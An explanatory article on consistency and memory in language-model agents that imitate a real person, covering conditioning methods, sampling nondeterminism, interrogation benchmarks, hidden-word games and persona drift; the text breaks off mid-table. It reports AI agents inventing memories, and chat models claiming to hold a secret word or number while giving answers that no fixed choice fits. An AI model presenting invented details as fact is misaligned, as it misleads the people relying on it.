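# Consistency and Memory in Language-Model Agents That Imitate a Specific Person

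## What is an agent that imitates one person, and when is it consistent?

An imitation agent is a language-model system that converses as one real person, called the source person. A language model is a program that predicts, piece by piece, how a text continues, and after training on an enormous amount of human writing it can converse in almost any voice. The source record is the recordings, transcripts, messages or written profile from which a builder makes the agent.

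Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the digital-currency company Circle, gave Anthropic's model Claude his podcast interviews, his public writing and a body of internal communications, at first to get help with drafts. He then opened the agent to his more than 1,000 employees, who can test ideas on it before bringing them to him, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). Sarah Baldeo, a cognitive neuroscientist who had spent a year travelling for work, built an agent for one user, her 15-year-old son. *Mom Who Travels For Work Builds AI Clone of Herself* (Landymore, 2026) retells her account of uploading screenshots of their texts and documents about her values and the family's rules. Her son soon asked the agent how to persuade her to let him hang out at a coffee shop in Chicago. Other people have given a chatbot a dead relative's messages.

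Agents that imitate a specific person differ from an assistant that has only learned its user's habits. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) calls such an assistant "personalized" and reserves "personal" for agents that replicate someone's voice and reasoning. A personalized assistant succeeds if its user is happy with it, but an imitation agent has the harder task of matching the answers of a real person, living or dead.

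### From source record to reply

Building such an agent starts with collecting records of the person, and each record shows only part of them. Baldeo's screenshots show how she writes to her son, which is presumably not how she writes to a colleague. Allaire's podcasts show a chief executive who knows the public is listening. Researchers have used long interviews and surveys of 500 questions, which cover a planned range of topics but record people as they present themselves to an interviewer. Wellyanto and colleagues used ten years of one author's private messages. Messages already exist, so nobody has to sit for an interview, and they contain the person's everyday phrasing. But they may never mention a topic such as policing, and the agent will still have to answer if someone asks about it.

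Next, the builder has to make this material influence the model's replies. The context window is the limited amount of text that a model can use when it produces a reply, including the reply itself. It is measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For Claude, a token is about 3.5 characters of English, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives the window size as 1 million tokens for the company's current models. Two hours of talk at 150 words a minute is 18,000 words, or roughly 30,000 tokens, which fits easily. Adam Dorrell, a software executive in the Straits Times article, gave his agent about two million words. That is well over 3 million tokens, so most of it has to stay outside the window at any given moment. Filling the window is also unwise, because accuracy and recall fall as the text grows longer, according to Anthropic.

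Builders have three ways to condition a model on a source record:

- With a prompt, the builder places the record, or a summary of it, ahead of the conversation, with an instruction to answer as the source person.
- With retrieval, the record stays in a memory store outside the model. For each new question, software picks out the few passages that seem to bear on it and copies them into the context window. The model produces its reply without the rest.
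- With fine-tuning, the builder trains the model further on the source person's own words. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, so the person's habits of speech no longer take up room in the window.

Many systems mix these methods. Wellyanto and colleagues, for example, combined a prompt with retrieval. Press accounts tend to describe every such agent as "trained" on somebody's writing, whether or not the model's weights were changed. Anthropic's API does not offer fine-tuning as a standard service, so an agent that an executive builds with Claude most likely uses instructions and supplied documents, with the weights unchanged.

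Before releasing a chat model, a company usually fine-tunes the model's weights to make it a helpful assistant, and Anthropic describes Claude this way. The imitation is therefore added on top of a character that the model already has.

The last stage is generation. The model gives every possible next token a score, converts the scores to probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. The draw is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random it is. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, the usual formula is:

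p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose an agent imitating Joan, an invented source person, is asked whether she would like tea or coffee. At a temperature of 1, the model gives tea a probability of 0.7 and coffee 0.3. The probability of tea rises to 0.84 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.60 at a temperature of 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the agent picks tea almost every time.

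Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee consistent answers. Anthropic notes that identical inputs can produce different outputs even at that setting. Developers also can't always change the temperature. The documentation of LiteLLM, a tool that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models, lists non-default temperatures among the settings that Claude Fable 5.1 rejects. Where a low temperature is available, it only makes answers to the exact same input more consistent, and in a real conversation the wording and everything before it will differ from last time.

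The model keeps nothing between calls. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the service as stateless by default, so the developer's software sends the whole conversation again with each new message. The developer can write some of the agent's earlier replies by hand, and the model will continue from them. When an agent seems to remember a remark from ten minutes ago, the remark is in the text that the software has just sent. Anthropic is testing an option that stores the conversation on its servers, but the stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request.

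A session is one continuous conversation. The model retains none of it afterward, so anything that should carry over to the next session has to go into a memory store.

### Agreement with itself, agreement with the person

Consistency is how well the agent agrees with itself, within a session or between sessions. Fidelity is how well it agrees with what the source person says, thinks or would say. An agent can easily have one without the other. Suppose someone asks Joan once a week for five weeks how far she trusts her town council, on a scale from 1 to 10, and each week puts the same question to two agents that imitate her, using a new session each time.

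| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Agent A | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Agent B | 2 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 5 |

Agent A is perfectly consistent but wrong. This is arguably the worse failure, since people tend to take a steady answer for a reliable one, and asking again won't expose the error. Agent B is right on average but inconsistent. A researcher who looks only at the last column will judge it accurate, while a neighbour who asks once may conclude that Joan despises the council. *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (2025) recounts that early tests of language models in assigned roles used this kind of average, checking whether a model's mean personality scores fitted the role. Only later work examined whether the scores held steady from one setting to another. Averaging over many people hides errors in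 a similar way. Wellyanto and colleagues warn that a model "can match a population while missing the person".

Inconsistency between sessions matters most when many people talk to the same agent. The podcaster Lenny Rachitsky's agent holds about 100 conversations a day. If two of Allaire's employees ask his agent about the same plan and get opposite answers, each will think they know what Allaire wants.

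Researchers in this field have used "consistency" in many senses. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists logical coherence, adherence to a role, retention of memories and stability of values among its meanings. Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) define it more narrowly in *PICON*, a method for interrogating agents that stand in for people. They count only contradictions in what the agent asserts, and they look for three kinds. Internal consistency fails when a simulated patient denies any drug allergies and later reports a severe reaction to penicillin. External consistency fails when a simulated student claims a degree subject that the named university does not teach. Retest consistency fails when an agent is asked the same question twice and gives two different ages.

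External consistency is different from fidelity. Kim and colleagues check whether the university and the course exist, but deliberately don't check whether the source person ever studied there. An agent could therefore pass on all three counts while describing somebody else's life.

They also had to account for evasion, because an agent that answers every question with "I'd rather not say" never contradicts itself. Their score for internal consistency is therefore the harmonic mean, 2ab / (a + b), of the share of questions that get a real answer (a) and the share of replies free of contradiction (b). An agent that evades half the questions and never contradicts itself scores 0.67 instead of 1.

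This definition leaves out style, preferences, values and personality. Kim and colleagues point out that people change their tone with the setting, that an outside tester cannot see what style the builder specified, and that a person can be outgoing and still like staying in. Those are good reasons when the agent plays an invented character, but they are weaker for an imitation agent, because its style can be compared with the source record. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) takes the broader view that a role shows in how an agent frames goals, handles relationships and uses language, as well as in the facts it gets right. It uses "fidelity" to mean faithfulness to an assigned role, whether or not the role is based on a real person. For an imitation agent, both content and style matter, and it helps to score them separately.

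Baldeo's agent shows why. Its advice to her son began "Your mom very much values new experiences", as if an assistant were describing her. Yet Baldeo said afterwards that she felt manipulated by her own reasoning. If her account is right, the agent matched something true about how she decides but not how she speaks.

Fidelity also covers things the source person never put on record. In Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here's What Happened Next*, a journalist talks to an agent that imitates them, built from an interview of nearly two hours. A team of researchers from Stanford and elsewhere had used the same method with more than 1,000 volunteers. The agent correctly answered that the family had dogs when the journalist was growing up, although the interview had mentioned only their current dogs. Asked for an embarrassing memory, it invented a story about losing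 its balance while dancing at a college party and falling onto a table of snacks. Joon Sung Park, a leader of the research, explained that when the agent lacks the true information, "it will try to make its best guess". It produced both answers this way, and only someone who knew the journalist's life could have told which was true. Invented memories can also make an agent inconsistent, because nothing in the source record would lead it to repeat the same story next time.

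### How consistent is the person?

Even Joan's own answers in the table vary (5, 6, 5, 4 and 5). A person's answers can vary because they misread a question, have a bad week, or hold no firm view until somebody asks for one. Test-retest agreement measures how often a person gives the same answers when asked the same questions again later. If Joan answers a 100-question survey twice, two weeks apart, and gives the same answer to 80 of the questions, her test-retest agreement is 80 percent.

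An agent that reproduces 60 of Joan's 100 answers is closer to her than that score suggests, because Joan herself reproduced only 80. A simple correction divides the agent's agreement with her by her agreement with herself, which gives 60 / 80 = 0.75.

An agent can match Joan more often than she matches herself, so her 80 percent is not strictly a ceiling. In the tea example, suppose that Joan chooses tea on seven days in ten, with no pattern. Her choices on two different days match with a probability of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. An agent that always answers "tea" matches her on 70 percent of days, and dividing 0.70 by 0.58 gives it a score of about 1.2. An agent that varies exactly as she does matches her on only 58 percent of days and scores 1.0. Which agent is the better imitation depends on the use. An employee who wants the best single guess at the boss's decision should probably prefer the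 steady agent, while a researcher who wants simulated people to vary as real people do should prefer the one that varies.

An agent should therefore "behave as consistently as the real individual it represents", rather than repeat itself perfectly. Kim and colleagues, who propose this standard, put real people through the same interrogation to learn how consistent they are.

How much an agent's answers may vary depends on the question. Joan's rating of her trust in the council can shift by a point, but an agent that gives two different birth years for her has failed by any human standard. The questions that Kim and colleagues repeat are mostly factual ones like this, about topics such as age, work and children.

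The timing of the second round also matters. Kim and colleagues repeat their questions at the end of the same session, when an agent may still have its first answers in the context window and can copy them. A new session prevents this. Human subjects can also repeat their answers from memory if the second round comes too soon, which is a reason to wait a couple of weeks. If the second round comes two years later, a changed answer may mean that Joan has changed her mind.

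## Why does the agent say different things in different sessions?

Suppose an agent imitates Joan, and her niece asks it twice where Joan spent her honeymoon. It answers Lisbon on Monday and the Lake District on Thursday, though nobody changed its instructions or the source record in between. Several different faults could cause this, and each needs its own fix.

### Forgetting and chance

"Lisbon" is stored only in the transcript of Monday's session, which Thursday's session never received. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, examined the other places where a chat system might keep a detail. The weights are the same for every user and stay fixed during a conversation. Servers save intermediate calculations to avoid repeating them, but the text fully determines those calculations, so they add no information. Many systems discard a model's hidden reasoning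 after each turn. Some products keep a memory across chats, but it is meant to store facts about the user, who here is the niece, not Joan.

The agent's answers differ between sessions because the model draws its tokens at random, and each draw constrains the ones that follow. For example, a reply that begins "We flew to" is very unlikely to continue with the Lake District, while "We drove up to" rules out Lisbon. Forgetting alone would not make the answers differ, since a calculator also keeps nothing between sums and still gives the same answer every time.

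### Why a temperature of zero is not enough

At a temperature of zero, the model decodes greedily, always taking the highest-scoring token. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, credits this setting with near-perfect agreement when a researcher repeats an identical prompt.

The remaining disagreement comes from other users' requests, which a server usually processes in the same batch as the agent's. The size of the batch can change the order in which the computer adds a long list of numbers, and because it rounds after each addition, a different order can change the last digit of the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a chip still gives the same result each time if it runs the same multiplication a thousand times on the same data. But the batch size can vary, and a user can't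 see or control the batch, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. When two tokens have almost equal scores, the tiny difference can change which one scores higher, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), and the two replies can differ from that token on.

The bigger problem is that real users word their questions differently. Suppose the agent's probability of answering "tea" is 0.52 when asked "Tea or coffee?" and 0.48 when asked "Coffee or tea?". An agent that samples will say tea about half the time with either wording. A greedy agent, which always picks the most probable answer, will say tea every time to the first question and coffee every time to the second. Greedy decoding thus turns a difference of four percentage points into a permanent contradiction, which a tester who always uses the same wording will never notice.

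Small changes in wording can change a model's answers. Lin recounts an experiment in which relabelling two moral dilemmas from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of GPT models' preferences. In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) compared the effects of wording and temperature. They gave five small open models 41 brief personas, such as "a biologist" or "a young person", and had them answer multiple-choice questions under 48 combinations of persona wording, question format and temperature. Answers were most stable at temperature zero, but question format caused more instability than temperature did. Even for the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, fewer than half of the questions that a persona got right under at least one combination were right under all 48. This is a strict test, and instability mostly fell as the models got bigger, so today's leading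 models should do better.

Average scores hide this inconsistency. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) changed the structure of the prompt on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, for example by shuffling the answer options. Accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point, yet on more than half of the questions a model's answer depended on the format. The models got under a third of these questions right, so they were presumably guessing at many of them, and a change in format can easily change a guess.

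### The range of people who fit the record

Whether Joan's agent has to guess depends on the source record. If the record names Lisbon and the passage is in the context window, the model gives Lisbon nearly all the probability, and differences in sampling or wording will rarely change the answer. So agents with a fully specified persona vary little between conversations. If the record doesn't contain the answer, the model still has to produce one, and it generates it anew each time. The story an agent told a Scientific American journalist about falling onto a table of snacks is an invented detail of this sort.

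Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that the model is more like an improviser than an actor who has studied one character. At any moment, the text so far is compatible with a range of characters, and the model's predictions are spread over that range, which narrows with each new sentence.

They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and answers yes-or-no questions until the other guesses it. When a user asks a chat model to think of an object, the model doesn't choose one. It generates each answer to fit the answers before it, and each answer rules out some of the objects that were still possible. If the user gives up and asks what the object was, the model names one that fits. If the user then regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well,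 which could not happen if it had chosen one at the start.

An imitation agent's source record narrows the possible versions of the person, just as answers already given do. Joan's record rules out many versions of her, but it is consistent with one who honeymooned in Lisbon, one who went to the Lake District and one who never had a honeymoon. The agent's reply on Monday selects one of these versions, and later replies tend to agree with it while it stays in the agent's context. Thursday's session starts without that reply, so the agent could select any of them.

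Shanahan and his co-authors present this as a description of behaviour and take no position on whether the model represents any characters internally. They mainly discuss the raw model, before a company trains it to be an assistant. Their description sometimes overstates the model's consistency, because it assumes that the model's answers always fit the conversation so far. Kocakir and Ugurdag tested this in November 2026 by playing five games of Bulls-and-Cows with ChatGPT Voice as the host. The host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits and tells the guesser how many digits are correct and how many are in the wrong place. ChatGPT claimed to have picked a number every time, but by the seventh turn at the latest, no possible number fitted its answers. In one game, its first six answers left only 73685, but when they guessed that number, it replied that two digits were correct.

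### Hangman and the hidden word

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, turned the twenty-questions argument into a theorem and an experiment. In hangman the host chooses a secret word and shows only its length, and the guesser proposes letters. Baldelli and colleagues consider a host whose reply depends only on the visible conversation. In symbols, the reply y_t comes from a distribution

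π(y_t | H_{t−1}, x_t)

where H_{t−1} is the conversation up to the previous turn and x_t is the guesser's latest message. No such host can keep the word open and also guarantee answers that fit one fixed word.

To prove this, suppose the board shows four blanks, and both "lamp" and "fork" are still possible. The guesser asks for an A. If the secret is "lamp", the host must reveal an A in second place, but if it is "fork", the host must say there is none. The conversation is identical in both cases, so the host's distribution over replies, π, is identical too. Even if the host replies at random, π can't guarantee the required answer in both cases. The host can avoid this only by writing the word down, either where the guesser can see it, which ends the game, or somewhere private.

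The experiment used four open models, with 50 games for each combination of model and method. A program played the guesser for four turns and then split the conversation into copies. In one copy it asked the model to reveal the word. In the others it asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the board. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and denied the rest.

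| Method | Hangman games passed, range over four models |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 2–12% |
| Four existing memory systems based on retrieval | 0–14% |
| All hidden reasoning kept | 82–98% |
| Private notes, rewritten at a fixed step each turn | 76–100% |

The retrieval systems failed because the secret word never appeared in the conversation, so they could not store it. One of them stored entries such as the user's wish to guess the letter "h". Private notes worked much better and took about a tenth of the space of the full reasoning. They were less reliable when the model had to decide when to write them. One model passed only 12 percent of games that way, against 92 percent when it wrote notes at a fixed step. Notes also helped less in a second task, in which the model played a patient with a hidden illness and scores with rewritten notes ranged from 18 to 96 percent.

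In November 2025 the same team tried hangman on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and all three played without a stored word. In the first turn, the reasoning summary in Gemini's interface showed that it had chosen "GALAXY". When the player guessed A, Gemini replied that the word had none, and the summary now referred to "JUNGLE".

Interfaces have changed somewhat since then. Kocakir and Ugurdag note that OpenAI now lets developers carry hidden reasoning forward, and that newer Claude models keep it by default. A model can therefore keep private notes during a conversation, if it uses its hidden reasoning that way. This doesn't help Joan's niece, because the notes don't carry over to her separate conversation.

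The hangman problem applies to imitation agents mainly between sessions. Within a session, an agent imitating Joan rarely needs to keep secrets. Once it has said that her honeymoon was in Lisbon, the answer is in the transcript and later replies can build on it. The next session starts without that transcript, so the invented honeymoon is lost, like the hidden word in hangman. The remedy is also the same. Something outside the model has to record the invention, preferably labeled as invented, and supply it in the next session. A builder could also fill the most common gaps in advance by asking Joan.

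### Different questions, different passages

An agent can fail to recall a fact that is in its memory store, because retrieval software picks passages by how well they match the question. "Where did you go on your honeymoon?" may bring up the right letter, while "Did you two travel much when you were first married?" brings up a letter about a camping trip. Ganesh and colleagues found that adding retrieval made models more accurate overall but introduced a new inconsistency, because different prompts fetched different documents. Average accuracy can hide this problem. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), rephrasing the questions hardly changed accuracy. Training a model to give similar answers to rephrased questions made it both more consistent and more accurate.

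A small calculation gives a sense of how quickly such misses add up. Suppose that the right passage about some fact reaches the window with probability 0.8. Otherwise the agent guesses among three values: A, which is true, with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2. Its answers in any one session then have these probabilities:

P(A) = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90
P(B) = 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06
P(C) = 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

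Two sessions agree if both give A, both give B or both give C:

0.90² + 0.06² + 0.04² = 0.8152

For ten such facts, the chance that two sessions agree on every one is

0.8152¹⁰ ≈ 0.13

So an agent that is right 90 percent of the time gives the same answer about a given fact in about 82 percent of pairs of sessions, and matches on all ten facts in only 13 percent of pairs.

The calculation assumes that the two sessions are independent and that each fact is found or missed independently of the others. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. If the niece uses the same words in both sessions, the search will probably find or miss the same passages both times. Agreement on one fact then rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.876, and agreement on all ten to 27 percent. If instead all ten facts are in a single letter, which each session finds or misses as a whole, all ten answers match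 about 64 percent of the time, although agreement on a single fact is still 82 percent. A tester who reports only the single-fact figure can't tell whether the contradictions are spread across every pair of sessions or concentrated in a few.

Greedy decoding would fix the inconsistency in this example, but only because the most likely guess happens to be true. If the probabilities were swapped, so that B had 0.5 and the truth 0.3, the greedy agent would give the truth whenever it has the passage and B whenever it doesn't. Two sessions would then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, compared with 0.75 under sampling.

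### When the provider changes the model

Monday's and Thursday's answers may also come from different models. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers can put a new version behind an unchanged model name without announcing it. It notes that OpenAI supplies an identifier with its replies to help developers notice such changes. Even if the stored passages are the same, the new model fills the gaps in them differently. Lin concludes that when a model's version changes, earlier evidence of its reliability no longer holds.

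An update may not change much. Lin also cites a study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's personality scores stayed stable for about four months, across two versions. But a builder can't know in advance how much an update will change the agent. To detect a sudden shift, a builder can regularly ask the agent a fixed list of questions about the source person, repeating the list several times each time to see how much the answers ordinarily vary.

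### Interrogating agents and people

*PICON*, an interrogation method by Kim and colleagues, gives the broadest comparison of how large this variation is in working systems. They took its techniques from a declassified CIA report on the Hungarian secret police. The questioner asks connected follow-up questions, confronts the subject with outside facts, and makes the subject repeat the story.

A session has 50 questions. The first ten are the basic factual questions that the interviewer repeats at the end. A language model writes each of the other 40 based on the previous answers. A second model picks out claims that a web search could check, and the interviewer asks the agent to confirm that the search found the right place or institution.

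Kim and colleagues score internal, external and retest consistency from 0 to 1. The internal score, as explained earlier, also penalises evasion. The external score is the harmonic mean of the share of turns that contain a checkable claim and the share of confirmed claims that web sources do not refute. The retest score is the share of the ten opening questions that get the same answer when repeated in the same session. None of the three scores measures speaking style.

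They questioned 63 people and eight groups of ten agents. One group came from Character.ai, a commercial service, and impersonated public figures. Two groups used the fine-tuned models OpenCharacter and Consistent LLM. The other five ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with prompts or retrieval. Of these, Twin 2K 500 comes closest to an imitation agent, since its profiles come from real people's answers to 500 survey questions. Another group used descriptive profiles written by a language model, from a study by Ang Li and others. They also asked the agents the ten basic questions again in a new session. The last two columns show the results of this repeat, one at a temperature of 1 and the other with greedy decoding and the questions in shuffled order.

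| Group | Internal | External | Retest, same session | New session | New session, greedy and shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Nemotron | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Character.ai | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.55 | – |
| DeepPersona | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Li's profiles | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
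| Twin 2K 500 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.40 |

No group matched people on all three scores together. People lost a few retest points because some replied "I already answered that", which the automatic judge counted as a different answer. People's external score is modest because only about half of their turns contained anything a search could check. Character.ai scored higher on that measure because it made more claims, even though web searches refuted more of them.

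An agent can score low on internal consistency because it leaves questions unanswered, even if it rarely contradicts itself. The Twin 2K 500 agents almost never contradicted themselves but gave a real answer to only 38 percent of the questions. The Consistent LLM agents, trained specifically for consistency, answered 20 percent. Both fine-tuned groups came last, but they ran on different underlying models from the prompted groups, so the comparison can't show that fine-tuning caused the low scores.

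Some contradictions were obvious, as when an agent that had introduced itself as a retired school librarian later said it worked at an elementary school in Mississippi. Others appeared only when three statements were compared. One agent named the spouse on its marriage certificate, then said that this person had died in 2004, and then gave the wedding date as 2018. No two of those statements conflict, so a test that compares answers in pairs would miss the problem. The factual errors included a tour company's website that did not exist and a master's programme that a real business school did not offer.

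Gaps in the profile seem to explain part of this. In a smaller trial with one agent per group, the interviewer spent the whole session on a single topic. Some agents became evasive. The Character.ai and Human Simulacra agents kept answering, but they made up details that weren't in their profiles and contradicted those details when the interviewer returned to them. Agents with broader profiles had fewer of these problems.

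The new-session columns are the most relevant to Joan's niece. Even the better groups changed roughly one in twelve to one in five of their answers to basic questions about themselves. With greedy decoding and shuffled questions, most of the prompted groups were slightly more consistent, but both fine-tuned groups were less consistent. There is no new-session figure for people, but few people would give a different birth year a week later. The human sample was also mostly Korean and recruited through acquaintances, and each group had only ten agents.

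Twin 2K 500 scored 0.95 when the repeat came in the same session and 0.79 when it came in a new one, as one would expect if an agent can copy answers that are still in its context. OpenCharacter showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.14 at the end of the long session and 0.59 in a new one. Access to its earlier answers did not help, and the forty questions in between apparently lowered its score.

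## Why does the imitation weaken during a long conversation?

An imitation agent can also change within a single session. Suppose Joan writes short, blunt messages and gives advice only when asked. An agent imitating her writes the same way at the start of a long chat with her niece, but forty replies later it is sending paragraphs of encouragement, each ending with an offer of further help. Researchers call this gradual shift away from the assigned person's manner or views persona drift.

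Researchers have proposed three main causes: the instructions at the start lose influence as more text follows them, the agent copies whoever it is talking to, and its training as an assistant pulls it back towards behaving like one.

### Instructions at the top of a growing text

The instruction to imitate Joan usually sits in the system prompt, text the developer places before the conversation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tested how long a chatbot keeps following such a prompt. They had two copies of a chatbot talk for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." Afterwards they went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question, and had the chatbot answer it. A short program scored the answer, for example by estimating how likely it was to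 be in French. Across 200 conversations with LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model from 2023, the chatbot gradually stopped following its prompt.

Their explanation involves attention, the calculation by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. A model does this in many parallel units called heads, and within each head the weights add up to 1. If α_{t,i} is the weight on token i at step t, the share that goes to the system prompt is

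π(t) = Σ α_{t,i}, summed over the tokens i of the system prompt

In the attention head that Li and colleagues plotted, the prompt's share of attention stayed almost flat while the chatbot wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. If the head had spread its attention evenly, the share of a 200-token prompt would have fallen gradually, from 10 percent when the text was 2,000 tokens long to 5 percent at 4,000. Using a simplified mathematical model, they argue that a chatbot's own words stay close to what the prompt already implies, while a partner's words can widen the range of what might come next. If they are right, the niece's messages weaken the influence of Joan's profile more than the agent's own replies do.

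The attention measurements came from a small model with a 4,096-token window. As the model's attention to the prompt fell, it also followed the prompt less closely. Li and colleagues hypothesize that the two declines are causally linked.

### Copying the partner

Li and colleagues also found that each chatbot increasingly followed its partner's prompt over the eight rounds, though it had never seen that prompt. A chatbot told only to write in French, for example, might pick up the joyful tone its partner had been told to use.

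In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) found the same tendency in newer models. They first had copies of the same model debate controversial topics for 20 turns, to see what style each model settles into. Then they paired different models. They converted each final reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style, and measured the distances between embeddings. On average, two different models ended up 23.6 percent closer after debating each other than after debating their own copies.

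GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way towards its partners' usual endpoints, and Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way. Claude Haiku tends to comment on the conversation itself, and models paired with it began doing so more often. But the models also moved a long way in directions unrelated to their partners, so copying explains only part of the change.

These were debates between models, and a human partner may have a different effect. Real people also pick up each other's phrases, so some copying by Joan's agent would be faithful to her. Only a comparison with her real conversations could show whether it copies more than she does.

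### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant character in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space may correspond to a character trait.

The researchers had three open models play 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 replies. A judge model rated how fully each reply took on the role, and the researchers discarded replies that didn't take it on. They averaged the activations over each role's remaining replies to get one point per role. Then they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most.

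In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles like reviewer and consultant. The model's default assistant lay almost at the consultant end. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis with a simpler calculation that gives a similar direction:

v = (average activation as the default assistant) − (average activation over fully played roles)

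They tested whether this direction affects behaviour by adding or subtracting multiples of v while the models were writing. When Qwen 3 32B was instructed to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. When they pushed it away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes often made models mystical and theatrical.

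The economist was one of 50 roles close to the assistant. Models typically adopted these roles while still identifying themselves as AIs. An agent that imitates a patient, well-organised professional may therefore slip into the assistant's voice more easily than one that imitates an eccentric, though Lu and colleagues did not test this.

They also tested what moves a model along the axis during a conversation, but they gave the models no role and measured drift away from the assistant, whereas drift toward it is what matters for Joan. Over conversations of up to 15 turns, coding and writing help kept the models close to the assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved them away. The position of a reply on the axis depended more on what the user had just asked than on where the model had been before. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent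 of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply.

If imitation agents behave similarly, the niece could make the agent sound like an assistant at any point by asking for a packing list, and a question about grief might bring Joan's voice back. The imitation may therefore seem to fade gradually partly because the subject changes.

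Lu and colleagues also built a brake, called activation capping. For activations h and an axis v scaled to length 1, it applies

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along the axis and τ is a threshold. The formula raises any position below τ to τ and leaves other positions unchanged. This floor cut harmful replies to manipulative role-play prompts by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on four tests of ability. In an imitation agent, it would strengthen the assistant character instead of the imitated person. Replacing min with max turns the floor into a ceiling, which would keep the agent away from the assistant end, but the experiments used only the floor. A ceiling also wouldn't bring the agent closer to Joan, since a model can move away from the assistant and toward some other character, as happened with the economist from São Paulo.

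### Do larger models drift more?

An early comparison suggested that larger models change more during a conversation. In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) had pairs of agents discuss 36 personal questions that psychologists had used to create closeness between people. The agents filled in 14 psychological questionnaires after 12, 24 and 36 questions, giving 40 scores. In most of the experiment, the agents had no assigned persona. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, 23 of the 40 scores showed no statistically significant change, compared with 6 for the 70-billion-parameter version and 7 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

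The large models drifted more than the small ones, partly because the small models often declined to play the person and replied that an AI has no such experiences. The large models did play the person, and the memories and feelings they invented became part of the conversation and could influence later answers.

Choi and colleagues then gave personas to two of the models that had drifted most. Llama 405B kept 10 or 16 scores stable, depending on the type of persona, up from 7 without one. GPT-4o kept 2 or 6 stable, compared with 5 without one. Assigning a persona therefore did not reliably prevent drift.

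Newer studies find that drift differs greatly between models, but they find no simple effect of model size. They also show that questionnaires, which Choi and colleagues relied on, can miss much of the drift.

### Steady answers, fading behaviour

In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) measured both how agents describe themselves and how they appear to observers. They gave seven models invented profiles with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD traits, each in three wordings. In the first experiment, every agent described a typical workday and completed a 12-item ADHD questionnaire about itself, scored from 0 to 36. Three observer models rated the description without access to the profile. On a sample of 20 descriptions, their ratings agreed closely with those of five psychologists.

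The researchers ran each combination of profile, model and wording 50 times in separate conversations. The assigned profile explained about 90 percent of the variation in scores. After they accounted for all three factors, about 7 percent remained, which is the variation between conversations that had the same setup.

That figure depends on how different the profiles are. If they had been half as far apart, the variance due to the profile would have been a quarter as large, and the same leftover variation would have made up about 22 percent of the total. Distinguishing Joan from her sister would be harder than distinguishing severe ADHD from almost none.

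In the second experiment, each agent talked for 18 turns with a neutral partner who asked simple questions. The average scores were as follows:

| Assigned traits | Self-description, turn 6 | Self-description, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
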